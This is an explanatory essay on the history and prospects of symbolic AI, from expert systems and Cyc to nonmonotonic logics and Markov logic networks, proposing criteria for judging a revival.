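# Whether symbolic AI could become viable again, and how to forecast it

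## What symbolic AI is and what "viable again" would mean

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence in which people write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, and a program reasons with them by logic and search. *Symbolic AI* (Eiter, 2024) credits Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, with a definition that stresses human-readable representations, so that a person can read one line of the system and know what it is about. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed the approach "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. For about three decades from the mid-1950s, "AI" mostly meant symbolic AI. Neural networks, which are functions whose many numerical weights are set by training on data, have since overtaken it. Today's leading systems are built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text.

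### Four rules and a dead car

A symbolic system small enough to read in full might help a mechanic with a car that will not start. It has four rules:

1. If the headlights are dim, the battery is weak.
2. If the battery is weak and the engine will not turn over, the car lacks charge.
3. If the car lacks charge and the battery is more than five years old, replace the battery.
4. If the car lacks charge and the battery is five years old or less, recharge the battery.

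The mechanic types in three facts: the headlights are dim, the engine will not turn over, and the battery is seven years old. The rules and facts together make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, checks which rules have an if-part that fits the facts, adds their then-parts to the facts, and starts again. This program contains nothing about cars. On the first pass only rule 1 fits, so the program adds "the battery is weak" to the facts. Rule 2 then fits and adds "the car lacks charge". Now rule 3 fits and rule 4 does not, because seven is more than five, and the system prints its advice to replace the battery.

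This is forward chaining. The engine can also run the rules backward from a possible conclusion ("replace the battery?"), working through rules 3, 2 and 1 until it reaches conditions that no rule can establish, such as the state of the headlights. It then asks the mechanic about those conditions. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, mostly worked backward, which is why its builders sometimes call it an evidence-gathering program in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*.

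The third part of a symbolic system is search, which four rules hardly need but larger systems do. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program of the same name that worked out how to assemble Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers from a customer's order. On average, three other rules could follow any given rule, so ten steps allowed 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, and a typical order took about 800 steps. R1 replaced most of this search with knowledge, which someone had to supply. McDermott put so much of it into the rules' if-parts that a rule almost never matched unless it was a correct next step. Only one subtask, placing modules along a data channel, forced the program to back up and try again.

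A neural network learns to diagnose the dead car from examples instead of from rules that someone has written. A programmer collects, say, five thousand old breakdowns, turns each into numbers (headlight brightness, battery age and so on) and attaches the repair that worked. The network multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through further layers of the same kind and produces a score for each repair. The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. After each batch of cases, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of shifts, the network gives "replace" a high score when the battery is old and the lights are dim. The ancestor of these systems was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future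 of Artificial Intelligence*, fed 400 light sensors into about 1,000 artificial neurons and produced a single output.

Suppose batteries improve and now last eight years. In the rule system, the mechanic changes one number in rule 3 and one in rule 4. The network needs new examples, because no one can point to the weight that holds the old five-year limit. The rule system can also list the rules behind its advice. Now suppose carmakers switch to headlights that stay bright until the battery is nearly flat. Rule 1 stops firing, so the chain of rules never starts, and the system gives no advice until a person notices and writes another rule. A network with enough of the new cars in its training data would have learned the change without anyone having to notice it. The work of entering knowledge into a symbolic system by hand and keeping it consistent is called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck,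 and it has been a problem throughout the history of symbolic AI.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Rules about batteries are far from general intelligence, but Newell and Simon's 1976 paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* made the classic claim that symbolic systems could achieve it: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

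A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns such as the bits that stand for "battery". It joins them into larger expressions and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression *designates* a thing if it lets the machine affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it. The machine *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process that the machine can carry out. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organized to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "General" means covering the range of human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

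A companion hypothesis holds that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means they generate candidate expressions and modify them until one passes a test. In chess, for example, a test for checkmate is easy to write, but nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves. A program therefore has to generate possible moves and guide its search with rough measures of their quality, which are often wrong.

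Newell and Simon presented their hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. As evidence for sufficiency they cited the growing list of working programs, and for necessity they cited computer models of how people solve problems. As negative evidence, they added that no rival theory was specific enough to test. Half a century later that argument no longer holds, because neural networks are a very specific rival. The hypothesis can't be rescued by noting that neural networks run on digital computers, which are symbol systems of a sort, because Newell and Simon's claim was about the architecture of the intelligent system itself. They wrote that it goes well beyond the truism that a universal computer can run any computation. The "necessary" half of the hypothesis therefore now depends on what happens inside trained networks, where some researchers think they find symbols.

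A full revival of symbolic AI needs the "sufficient" half to be true. The success of neural networks cannot refute that half, because it only concerns what someone could build, regardless of the resources required.

### From the Logic Theorist to the bust

The programs came before the hypothesis. In 1956 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. By the 1970s much of the excitement had moved to expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge of one subject.

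MYCIN, built at Stanford, used hand-written rules to give advice on antibiotics. Its builders compared its prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford specialists and three less senior people, and with the treatment each patient had actually received (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*). Eight outside experts graded the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of their ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Prescribing from a case summary is also only part of a doctor's work, but on that task the hand-written rules were competitive with trained specialists.

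R1, which Digital called XCON, was the commercial success. In June 1980 it had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components. During a two-month trial on 50 orders, six experts found 12 errors in its knowledge. After the rules responsible were corrected, R1 configured all the resubmitted orders correctly. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* later put the savings at $25 million a year. It also reported that Du Pont was running 200 systems of this general kind and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

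*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes the resulting maintenance burden. XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen changes each working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to alter, and Digital was paying for a new rule language and a rewrite to keep it manageable.

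Then the business contracted. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives an estimate of about $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone, and follows four of the best-known specialist firms to their ends; none exists today. (Writers disagree about whether there was an earlier slump. Senator and IEEE Spectrum both count an "AI winter" in the 1970s, while Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* holds that it never happened and that the real one came in the late 1980s.)

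Any forecast depends heavily on why the expert systems boom ended, and Senator's explanation fits better than IEEE Spectrum's. In Senator's account, firms tried to sell "shells", inference engines without knowledge, but customers wanted the knowledge, which was the expensive part. The finished systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their subject, could not learn, and cost a lot to maintain. They also often solved the wrong problem, since diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's work. Cheaper hardware does not solve these problems. IEEE Spectrum blames the hardware, saying that expert systems needed special machines and cheap desktop computers undercut them. But according to Du Pont's program director in Time, expert systems already ran on ordinary computers during the boom, and it ended anyway, so hardware does not fully explain the decline.

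Rules survived, though, as a feature of Oracle's databases and other business software. Eiter says symbolic methods still work well for checking chip designs, scheduling and configuring industrial plants, and argues that learning is of limited value for scheduling and configuration, where constraints are strict and data are missing.

### Three senses of "viable"

So symbolic AI never went away by one standard, but has not been competitive for more than thirty years by another. People who ask about a revival often switch between these standards. *Is symbolic AI more relevant than ever?*, an opinion piece by Roden, the founder of a software company, favors the old approach, but the machine it describes uses neural networks for perception and symbols for decisions. That would disappoint anyone hoping for a better MYCIN. It helps to separate three outcomes and define in advance what would count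 as each.

Symbolic AI would be viable *in the strong sense* if a purely symbolic system matched or beat the leading general AI systems. To test this, an independent examiner could write several hundred new tasks of the kinds people now give to those systems, including programming, answering questions about long documents and solving math problems. The symbolic system would pass if it completed at least as many tasks as the best public neural system at a comparable cost, and if its makers used no trained neural network at any stage, even to draft the rules. Success in a single domain would not be enough, so a system like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess, would not qualify.

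Symbolic AI is viable *as a component* if a symbolic engine does work that a leading system could not do as well without it. The engine might be a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a formula of true/false variables can be true) or a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof). The test is to disconnect the engine, give the neural part the computing time this frees up, and run the same tasks again. The engine passes if the score clearly drops. It must also perform some real inference or checking, because pocket calculators are symbolic too, and counting them would make the question trivial.

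*As a product*, symbolic AI is viable if neural systems write symbolic programs that run without any neural network and compete with trained networks. In the garage example, a language model could write the diagnostic rules, thousands of them if necessary, and the owner would then switch the model off. The rules and a network trained on past breakdowns would each diagnose a thousand new ones. The comparison should cover accuracy, running costs and a year of upkeep, since XCON was hard to maintain. If the rules do at least as well as the network, they pass for that task. A forecast would also have to state how many tasks they must pass.

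The strong sense sets much the hardest standard, because a revived symbolic approach would have to catch up with the AI systems of December 2026 while they keep improving. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach a 50% success rate on checkable tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It also found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof also came with a formal version for Lean, a proof assistant whose checker is a symbolic program, which is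 mild evidence for viability in the component sense.

### "Could it happen?" and "when?"

Whether symbolic AI could become viable again and when it might are different questions, and good evidence on one may be useless for the other. The first depends on whether a system can acquire knowledge without people typing it in, and whether search can stay manageable as the rules multiply. One convincing prototype would shift the odds a lot, and so would a proof that no prototype can work. The date depends on how many people are working on these problems, how fast their results improve, and how long comparable methods sat idle before they came back. Newell and Simon addressed the first question when they wrote that no limits to their hypothesis had yet become apparent. Minsky addressed the question of timing in 1967, when he wrongly predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would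 be substantially solved "within a generation".

Neural networks also went through a long gap between first proving useful and breaking through. After Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, he and Yoshua Bengio used them to recognize printed and written characters, and American banks soon adopted the technique for processing checks. This showed that the method worked for at least one task, but nobody could have used it to predict that the breakthrough would come in 2012, because the timing depended on digital data that did not yet exist and on chips that other people would design for video games.

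## The view that symbolic AI failed for lasting reasons

Neural networks needed more data and faster chips to succeed. Many researchers think no comparable advance would revive symbolic AI, because it already had enough computing power and good logic. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (Vityaev and Mantsivoda, 2025) makes the point about logic, even though it proposes a logical system of its own. Logicians worked so hard on resolution, a standard method of automated proof, that its handbook runs to more than two thousand pages. Others devised logics with subtler notions of truth than true and false. Neither effort came close to what neural networks can do, which the paper attributes mainly to the classical systems' inability to learn.

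### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the longest test of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense in logic. Marcus says in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that the field's founders thought about how symbolic AI might work, and that Lenat was the first to make a determined attempt to get it working.

Lenat wanted to fix brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to fail absurdly outside their subject. If someone tells a skin-disease program that a rusty car has reddish spots, it may diagnose measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the project, describes knowledge that such programs lack, such as that wet metal may rust and that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

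*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) discusses the sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To infer this, a program must know that people live for one continuous stretch of time, that they react only to events they are aware of, that news of famous people travels, and that people take an interest in what happens to a bitter enemy. Encyclopedias leave these facts out because every reader knows them.

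The Cyc project planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia along with the common sense behind it. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and one person could encode a paragraph a day. The job would therefore take about 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade. The plan depended on the work getting easier. At first each article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. Cyc would also help by drawing analogies with material already encoded, and eventually it might read some of the articles by itself.

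Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team had spent a person-century on the project and written about a million axioms covering 100,000 concepts. He argued that a program could not learn all this from text. In "the box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, while in "the pen is in the box" it is for writing. Lenat held that word statistics could not settle such cases, but a few facts about boxes and pens made them trivial. He concluded that people had to type in a critical mass of knowledge first, and that learning would follow. This was reasonable to believe in 1995, but it turned out to be wrong. Large language models trained on text now handle such sentences routinely, without anyone entering facts about boxes and pens by hand.

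Lenat kept pushing back his forecasts for Cyc. Around 1990 he expected it to start acquiring knowledge largely by itself by 1995. In 1995 he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that it would have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as much as he thought a typical person knows. In 2016 he declared Cyc more or less done, and the company Lucid began selling it to hospitals and banks. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports one success, in which Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organization chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they were acquainted. But to load a new customer's knowledge, Lucid's staff still interviewed experts and went through documents, much as the builders of expert systems had done in the 1980s.

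Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. (Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, says that $100 million went into the first decade alone. That is hard to reconcile with a person-century of work, since it would mean $1 million per person-year.) If knowledge made further knowledge easier to acquire, the cost of an assertion should have collapsed. It fell only about sevenfold, from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. Practice brings roughly that much improvement over decades in many industries, and the later assertions were probably easier, because many of them formalized business rules that customers had already written down.

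One project can't prove that the job is impossible. Cyc was secretive, it never competed on public benchmarks, and Doug Lenat's convictions shaped it for four decades. Most of its record is also evidence only against entering knowledge by hand, not against a program that learned the same million axioms by itself. But some of Cyc's problems would remain even if the knowledge were learned automatically. The general inference engine was too slow for a knowledge base of that size, so the team wrote special-purpose engines, eventually more than 1,100 of them. The team also gave up completeness, so Cyc could miss conclusions that followed from its axioms. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a magnificent experiment and concludes from it that capturing the world requires more than logic.

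### Dreyfus on skill

Lenat assumed that enough people could write the knowledge down. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, he argued that experts do not work from rules at all, so there are no rules for interviewers to extract.

Learning to drive shows what he meant. An instructor tells a beginner to change gear at a certain speed. With practice the driver goes by the sound of the engine, and years later changes gear without noticing. The Dreyfus brothers describe five stages from novice to expert, with rules mattering mainly at the beginning. An expert pressed for rules recalls the ones beginners learn, and a program built from them performs like a good beginner. To show how little experts rely on deliberate reasoning, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master,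 add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

Dreyfus also had a more abstract argument. In the garage example, dim headlights mean a weak battery. But mud on the headlights makes them dim too, and so does looking at them in bright sunshine. A mechanic discounts such cases without being told to. If a programmer adds a rule about mud, that rule will have exceptions as well, and so will the rules about those. People stop this regress, Dreyfus thought, because they already understand the situation they are in, and this understanding isn't made of further rules. (The regress is related to what logicians call the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an event leaves unchanged.)

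The Kaplan demonstration is weaker than it looks, because it involved one player and shows at most that good chess doesn't need conscious calculation. Kaplan's brain could still have been following rules that he had no access to. A machine also might not do a task the way people do. In Newell and Simon's terms, Dreyfus attacked the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, but a revival only requires them to be sufficient. MYCIN competed with specialists using typed-in rules, and Deep Blue won at chess by examining enormous numbers of positions, without anything like a master's intuition. The Dreyfus brothers did accept R1 as an exception because, they argued, even experienced people configure computers by working through combinations.

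Neural networks support much of Dreyfus's diagnosis, because they learn skills from examples and nobody can read the rules off their weights. He also thought that machines would need a body and human concerns to have intelligence like ours. That view has held up less well, because large language models have become very capable without either.

His argument applies to more than hand-written systems like Cyc. If no set of rules over recognizable concepts can capture skill, then a program that learns such rules will fail for the same reason Lenat's staff did. But the evidence mostly concerns experts who could not state their rules, which leaves open whether a program could find workable rules in the data.

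### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, drew a general moral from seventy years of AI. Its argument has four premises, which Sutton presents as observations from history:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers enjoy it.
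3. In the long run the approach levels off, and can even hold back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies ever more computation to search and learning.

The last two premises rest on the falling price of computation. A researcher with a project of a few years plans for roughly the computers available today, and building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results from them. Soon afterward, much more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He concludes that people should stop building in what they know about space or objects and build only methods that can discover such things.

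Sutton's examples are chess, Go, vision and speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition for programs that understood speech. Some teams programmed in their knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which treat an utterance as a chain of unseen states, each producing different sounds with different probabilities. The recognizer looks for the chain that best explains the recorded sounds. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won, and the rest of language processing gradually turned to statistics too.

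According to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the project, the competition's winner, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, understood 95% of its test sentences, compared with 44% for the entry from the research firm BBN. But Harpy had an easier task, because its grammar allowed an average of about 33 possible next words at each point in a sentence, while BBN's allowed about 195. People wrote Harpy's grammar and pronunciation dictionary by hand, and its builders compiled both into one large network that the program could search efficiently. The result is therefore better evidence for search than for learning.

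Over the following decades, models trained on recordings became standard. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft improved on them by using a deep neural network for the part of a speech recognizer that scores sounds. Their paper, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reports that this cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

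Machine translation changed more slowly. Early systems used grammars and dictionaries written by linguists. In 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, which used Canada's bilingual parliamentary records to estimate how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one. Their program used no grammar rules and translated 48% of 73 test sentences acceptably. The result was promising, but Google Translate still used the rule-based program Systran for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system. It began replacing that system with a neural network in 2016. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes how general-purpose networks trained on vast amounts of text, such as GPT-3 and its successors, have since displaced linguistic rules across language processing.

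The trend is real, but the argument from it has two weaknesses. Sutton chose the cases and left out areas such as scheduling and industrial configuration, where hand-written constraints are still in use. He also set no deadline for "in the long run", so a defender of the argument can always say that the breakthrough in scheduling hasn't happened yet.

A bigger problem with using Sutton's essay against symbolic AI is that search is one of the two methods he says scale. Deep Blue searched explicit chess positions by explicit rules, so it was a symbolic program by any ordinary definition. The approaches that lost out in that example were mostly symbolic too, but they tried to use human chess knowledge to avoid searching, as R1 did with knowledge of computer parts. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, cites Stockfish, today's top chess program, as a complication. Stockfish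 combines a search routine that people have refined for years with a small neural network that judges positions. Breunig also notes that companies often can't measure the steps that lead to a good result, which leaves a learning program with nothing to learn from.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learned systems are full of human design. People designed the front end of image-labeling networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in the frame. They also choose the architecture, assemble the training examples and write the labels, so the human work has moved elsewhere. Brooks thinks the results suffer when nobody builds in a useful fact. One network read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no driver would make, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He also wanted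 researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks is right that people design much of a learned system, but little of that design is symbolic AI. A network built to recognize objects anywhere in a picture contains no statement about any object, and a person who labels a photo "stop sign" has not written down what makes something a stop sign. Brooks also worried about cost and thought that slowing progress in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical, but developers have since trained far larger networks, which now lead the field.

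Even if all four premises hold, they count only against hand-written symbols. A program that used large amounts of computation to find its own concepts and rules would be doing what Sutton recommends, as long as it kept improving with more computation.

### Sun's traffic light

A newer argument is against explicit reasoning itself, whether people or machines write the symbols. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from what he calls the Compression Principle. Every computational model simplifies reality, and symbolic reasoning makes up for what the simplification leaves out. He argues that models therefore need less explicit reasoning afterward as they keep more of the world's detail. Symbolic AI dominated when memory was scarce and data were hard to collect, because builders had to simplify drastically.

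His example is a busy intersection, with cars at various speeds, pedestrians, a wet or dry road, and drivers with their own intentions. No driver can take all this in, so the traffic light reduces it to red, yellow or green, and the driver needs only the trivial inference that red means stop. This reduction loses information. The light may be red while a truck is crossing, or at three in the morning with nobody around. The driver stops both times, and no reasoning from "red" alone can distinguish the two situations.

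If all vehicles drove themselves, sensed their surroundings and shared data, they could work out when it was safe to proceed without traffic lights. People would still need the lights, because a pedestrian can't inspect what hundreds of cars are computing, a traffic engineer can't check millions of changing trajectories, and a regulator can't write laws about the numbers inside a neural network. The lights would therefore remain as an interface between the machines and the people around them. Sun expects specifications, safety rules and formal proofs to remain for the same reason.

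The account fits perception well. A camera image contains far more information than any list of symbols extracted from it, and a network that works on the full image can use the difference. The account fits problems such as chess and arithmetic badly, because the difficulty there lies in working out consequences. A chess position, together with the rules and a record of earlier moves, includes everything that matters, yet finding the best move still takes an enormous search. The axioms of arithmetic likewise omit no detail of the world that their theorems depend on. A richer model of the position or the axioms would not remove the difficulty. Sun's wording blurs the distinction between missing information and consequences not yet worked out. He says that reasoning compensates for omitted information, and also that no reasoning can recover information that the model never represented. Both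 can be true only if reasoning works out what the model already implies, and however detailed the model is, it may imply a great deal.

Even driverless cars need some symbols at an intersection. If two arrive together and either could safely go first, they need an agreed rule about who yields.

Sun offers a historical interpretation and a thought experiment, without measurements. He also qualifies his thesis by saying that rich models will still need to plan and infer, and that AI systems will go on using symbols wherever that saves computation. These qualifications make the thesis hard to test. When a neural system produces a mathematical proof along with a version for the proof assistant Lean, the symbolic checker may have done work that the neural system could not do as well alone, which would make it viable as a component. Or it may have been there to reassure mathematicians, as Sun would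 expect. Only an experiment that removed the checker during the proof search would show which explanation is right.

Vityaev and Mantsivoda take a similar view of logic in mathematics. They describe formal inference as a way to write down and verify results already found by intuition. They suspect that language models are better at finding results, because intuition narrows the vast number of possible steps. If they are right, automating knowledge entry would not be enough to make purely symbolic AI viable, since the program would still be poor at discovery. The system they propose still uses symbols, learning explicit causal rules from data and attaching a probability to each.

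## The hope for better logics of uncertainty and exceptions

Vityaev and Mantsivoda say that symbolic AI, besides lacking learning, used a logic too rigid for everyday knowledge because it treated every statement as simply true or false. Better logic might cure this fault, but they doubt it was the crucial one, and two famous systems support their view. MYCIN attached numbers to its rules to show how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion, and Cyc treated most of its assertions as true by default. Both avoided this rigidity but still needed people to write down what they knew. However, many of the methods in such programs were improvised. Since the late 1970s logicians have tried to work out properly how a program should reason with exceptions and doubt, and their results are the best guide to how much another advance in logic would help.

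### Birds that don't fly

A program given the premises that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can prove that Tweety flies. Suppose we then add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. In classical logic the first proof still holds, because new premises don't invalidate any of its steps. Whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added, a property logicians call monotony. The program can now prove both that Tweety flies and that Tweety doesn't, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

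If the rule is changed to "all birds except penguins fly", a program that knows only that Tweety is a bird can no longer conclude that Tweety flies, because it would first have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin. The list of exceptions also has no natural end. In *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, recounts that Minsky used ostriches and dead birds that year to argue that logic was unsuitable for common sense. Minsky's criticism included the new logics that McCarthy and others had designed for this purpose.

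In these nonmonotonic logics, new information can cancel an old conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the field matured in 1980, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published an issue devoted to it. Reiter had proposed one of these logics, default logic, in a 1979 technical report, *A Logic for Default Reasoning*. Its rules have three parts, as in this one for birds: if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x flies, conclude that x flies.

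A default's assumption has to be consistent with everything the program ends up believing, including the conclusions of its other defaults, so the definition is circular. Reiter handled this by guessing and checking. His method starts with a candidate set of beliefs, applies every default whose assumption the set does not contradict, and collects all that follows. If the result is the original set, it is an "extension", a coherent way of filling in the missing facts. In the only extension for Tweety the penguin, Tweety doesn't fly. Other theories have several extensions. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, then Richard Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A cautious program believes only what all the extensions share, so it doesn't conclude either way about Nixon.

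McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, took a different route. The program's axiom is that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and circumscription adds that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. If A(P) stands for the axioms and P for "abnormal", the program assumes

A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q [A(Q) ∧ Q < P]

This means that P satisfies the axioms, and that no predicate Q satisfies them if Q is true of only some of the things P is true of. If the program is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, nothing has to be abnormal, so it concludes that Tweety flies. Once it is also given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, Tweety has to be abnormal, and the conclusion no longer follows. But McCarthy's formula covers all possible predicates, which makes it a formula of second-order logic, and no proof procedure for second-order logic can find every valid conclusion.

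### The gun that unloads itself

The designers of these logics hoped above all to solve the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. From axioms about what painting and moving do, classical logic can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because the axioms don't rule out that moving an object changes its color. The programmer has to add an axiom that moving an object doesn't change its color, and another that painting an object doesn't move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the programmer would need nearly 100,000 such axioms. A single default, that facts persist unless something changes them, ought to replace them all.

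In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested this on a tiny example that became known as the Yale shooting problem. (Drew McDermott, who had helped invent one of the logics, is not the McDermott who wrote R1.) A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a man with a loaded gun kills him and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive, and every fact persists through every event unless something is abnormal. Circumscription then minimizes the abnormalities.

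The intended story has one abnormality, the man's death. In another story, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the man survives, so the only abnormality is the unloading. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are minimal, and the logic supports only conclusions that hold in both stories. About the man's fate, that means only that he is either alive or dead after the shot. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in default logic and in McDermott's own system.

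The obvious repair is to prefer stories in which abnormal things happen as late as possible, and two researchers soon found ways to build that preference into the logic. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference now determined the conclusions and the logic only recorded it. The preference can also be wrong. If years pass between the wait and the shot, a sensible person would guess that someone had unloaded the gun. McDermott later attacked the idea that most reasoning is deduction, and Doyle (1987) largely agreed in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*.

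They turned out to be too pessimistic. Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that they had tested a translation of McCarthy's abnormality axioms rather than the default Reiter had proposed for the frame problem. In 1987 other researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already ran a form of default logic, since it treats a statement as false when it fails to prove it. This led to answer set programming, in which a programmer writes defaults as one-way rules and a solver computes the possible sets of conclusions using techniques from SAT solvers.

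One-way rules prevent the conclusion that the gun unloaded itself. That conclusion depends on reasoning backward, from the assumption that the man survived to the inference that the gun was not loaded and must have become unloaded during the wait. An ordinary logical implication permits this backward step, but a rule that runs only from "loaded gun fired" to "dead" does not. No rule leads from waiting to an unloaded gun, so the gun stays loaded and the man dies. By 2001 a program built this way, the RCS Advisor, was checking whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver in orbit if several parts of its control system failed. Circumscription also became workable again. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* uses it in a formalism that handles simultaneous actions, indirect effects and continuous change.

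Logicians more or less solved the technical frame problem, so programmers no longer have to list everything that stays the same, but they still have to list what changes. The rules in the RCS Advisor described the system's switches and wiring, which was feasible because engineers had designed the system and knew how it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, in which a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If a spoon is in the cup, the spoon moves too. A logic can derive that consequence once someone has written that things move with their containers, but it won't show when that rule is missing.

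### Putting weights on rules

A default such as "birds fly" also leaves out how often it holds, which matters whenever a program has to weigh one default against another. Early probabilistic logics allowed statements such as "90% of birds fly". According to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), these logics added probability to the full power of logic and took too much computation to run on large problems. They also "largely glossed over" where the probabilities came from.

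Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, answered part of that complaint. A person writes rules in ordinary logic, and each rule gets a weight. A situation that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a complete situation x is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which rule i holds in x, and Z is the total of the exponential terms over all possible situations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

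Suppose Anna and Bob share an office, and the only rule is that if someone has the flu, so does their officemate. The rule has two cases, one from Anna to Bob and one from Bob to Anna. Its weight is 1.1, about the natural logarithm of 3, so each case that holds multiplies a situation's score by 3.

| Situation | Cases that hold | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the flu | 2 | 9 | 37.5% |
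| Neither has it | 2 | 9 | 37.5% |
| Only Anna has it | 1 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Only Bob has it | 1 | 3 | 12.5% |

Z is 24, the sum of the scores. If Anna is ill, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability that Bob is ill becomes 9/12, or 75%. If Bob is healthy anyway, the program still works, because this is just one of the less likely cases. An infinite weight would make the rule an ordinary logical law, and a weight of zero would make it irrelevant. The weight can also be learned from data. If records show that people sharing an office match in 90% of cases, training raises the weight to about 2.2, at which the model also gives 90%.

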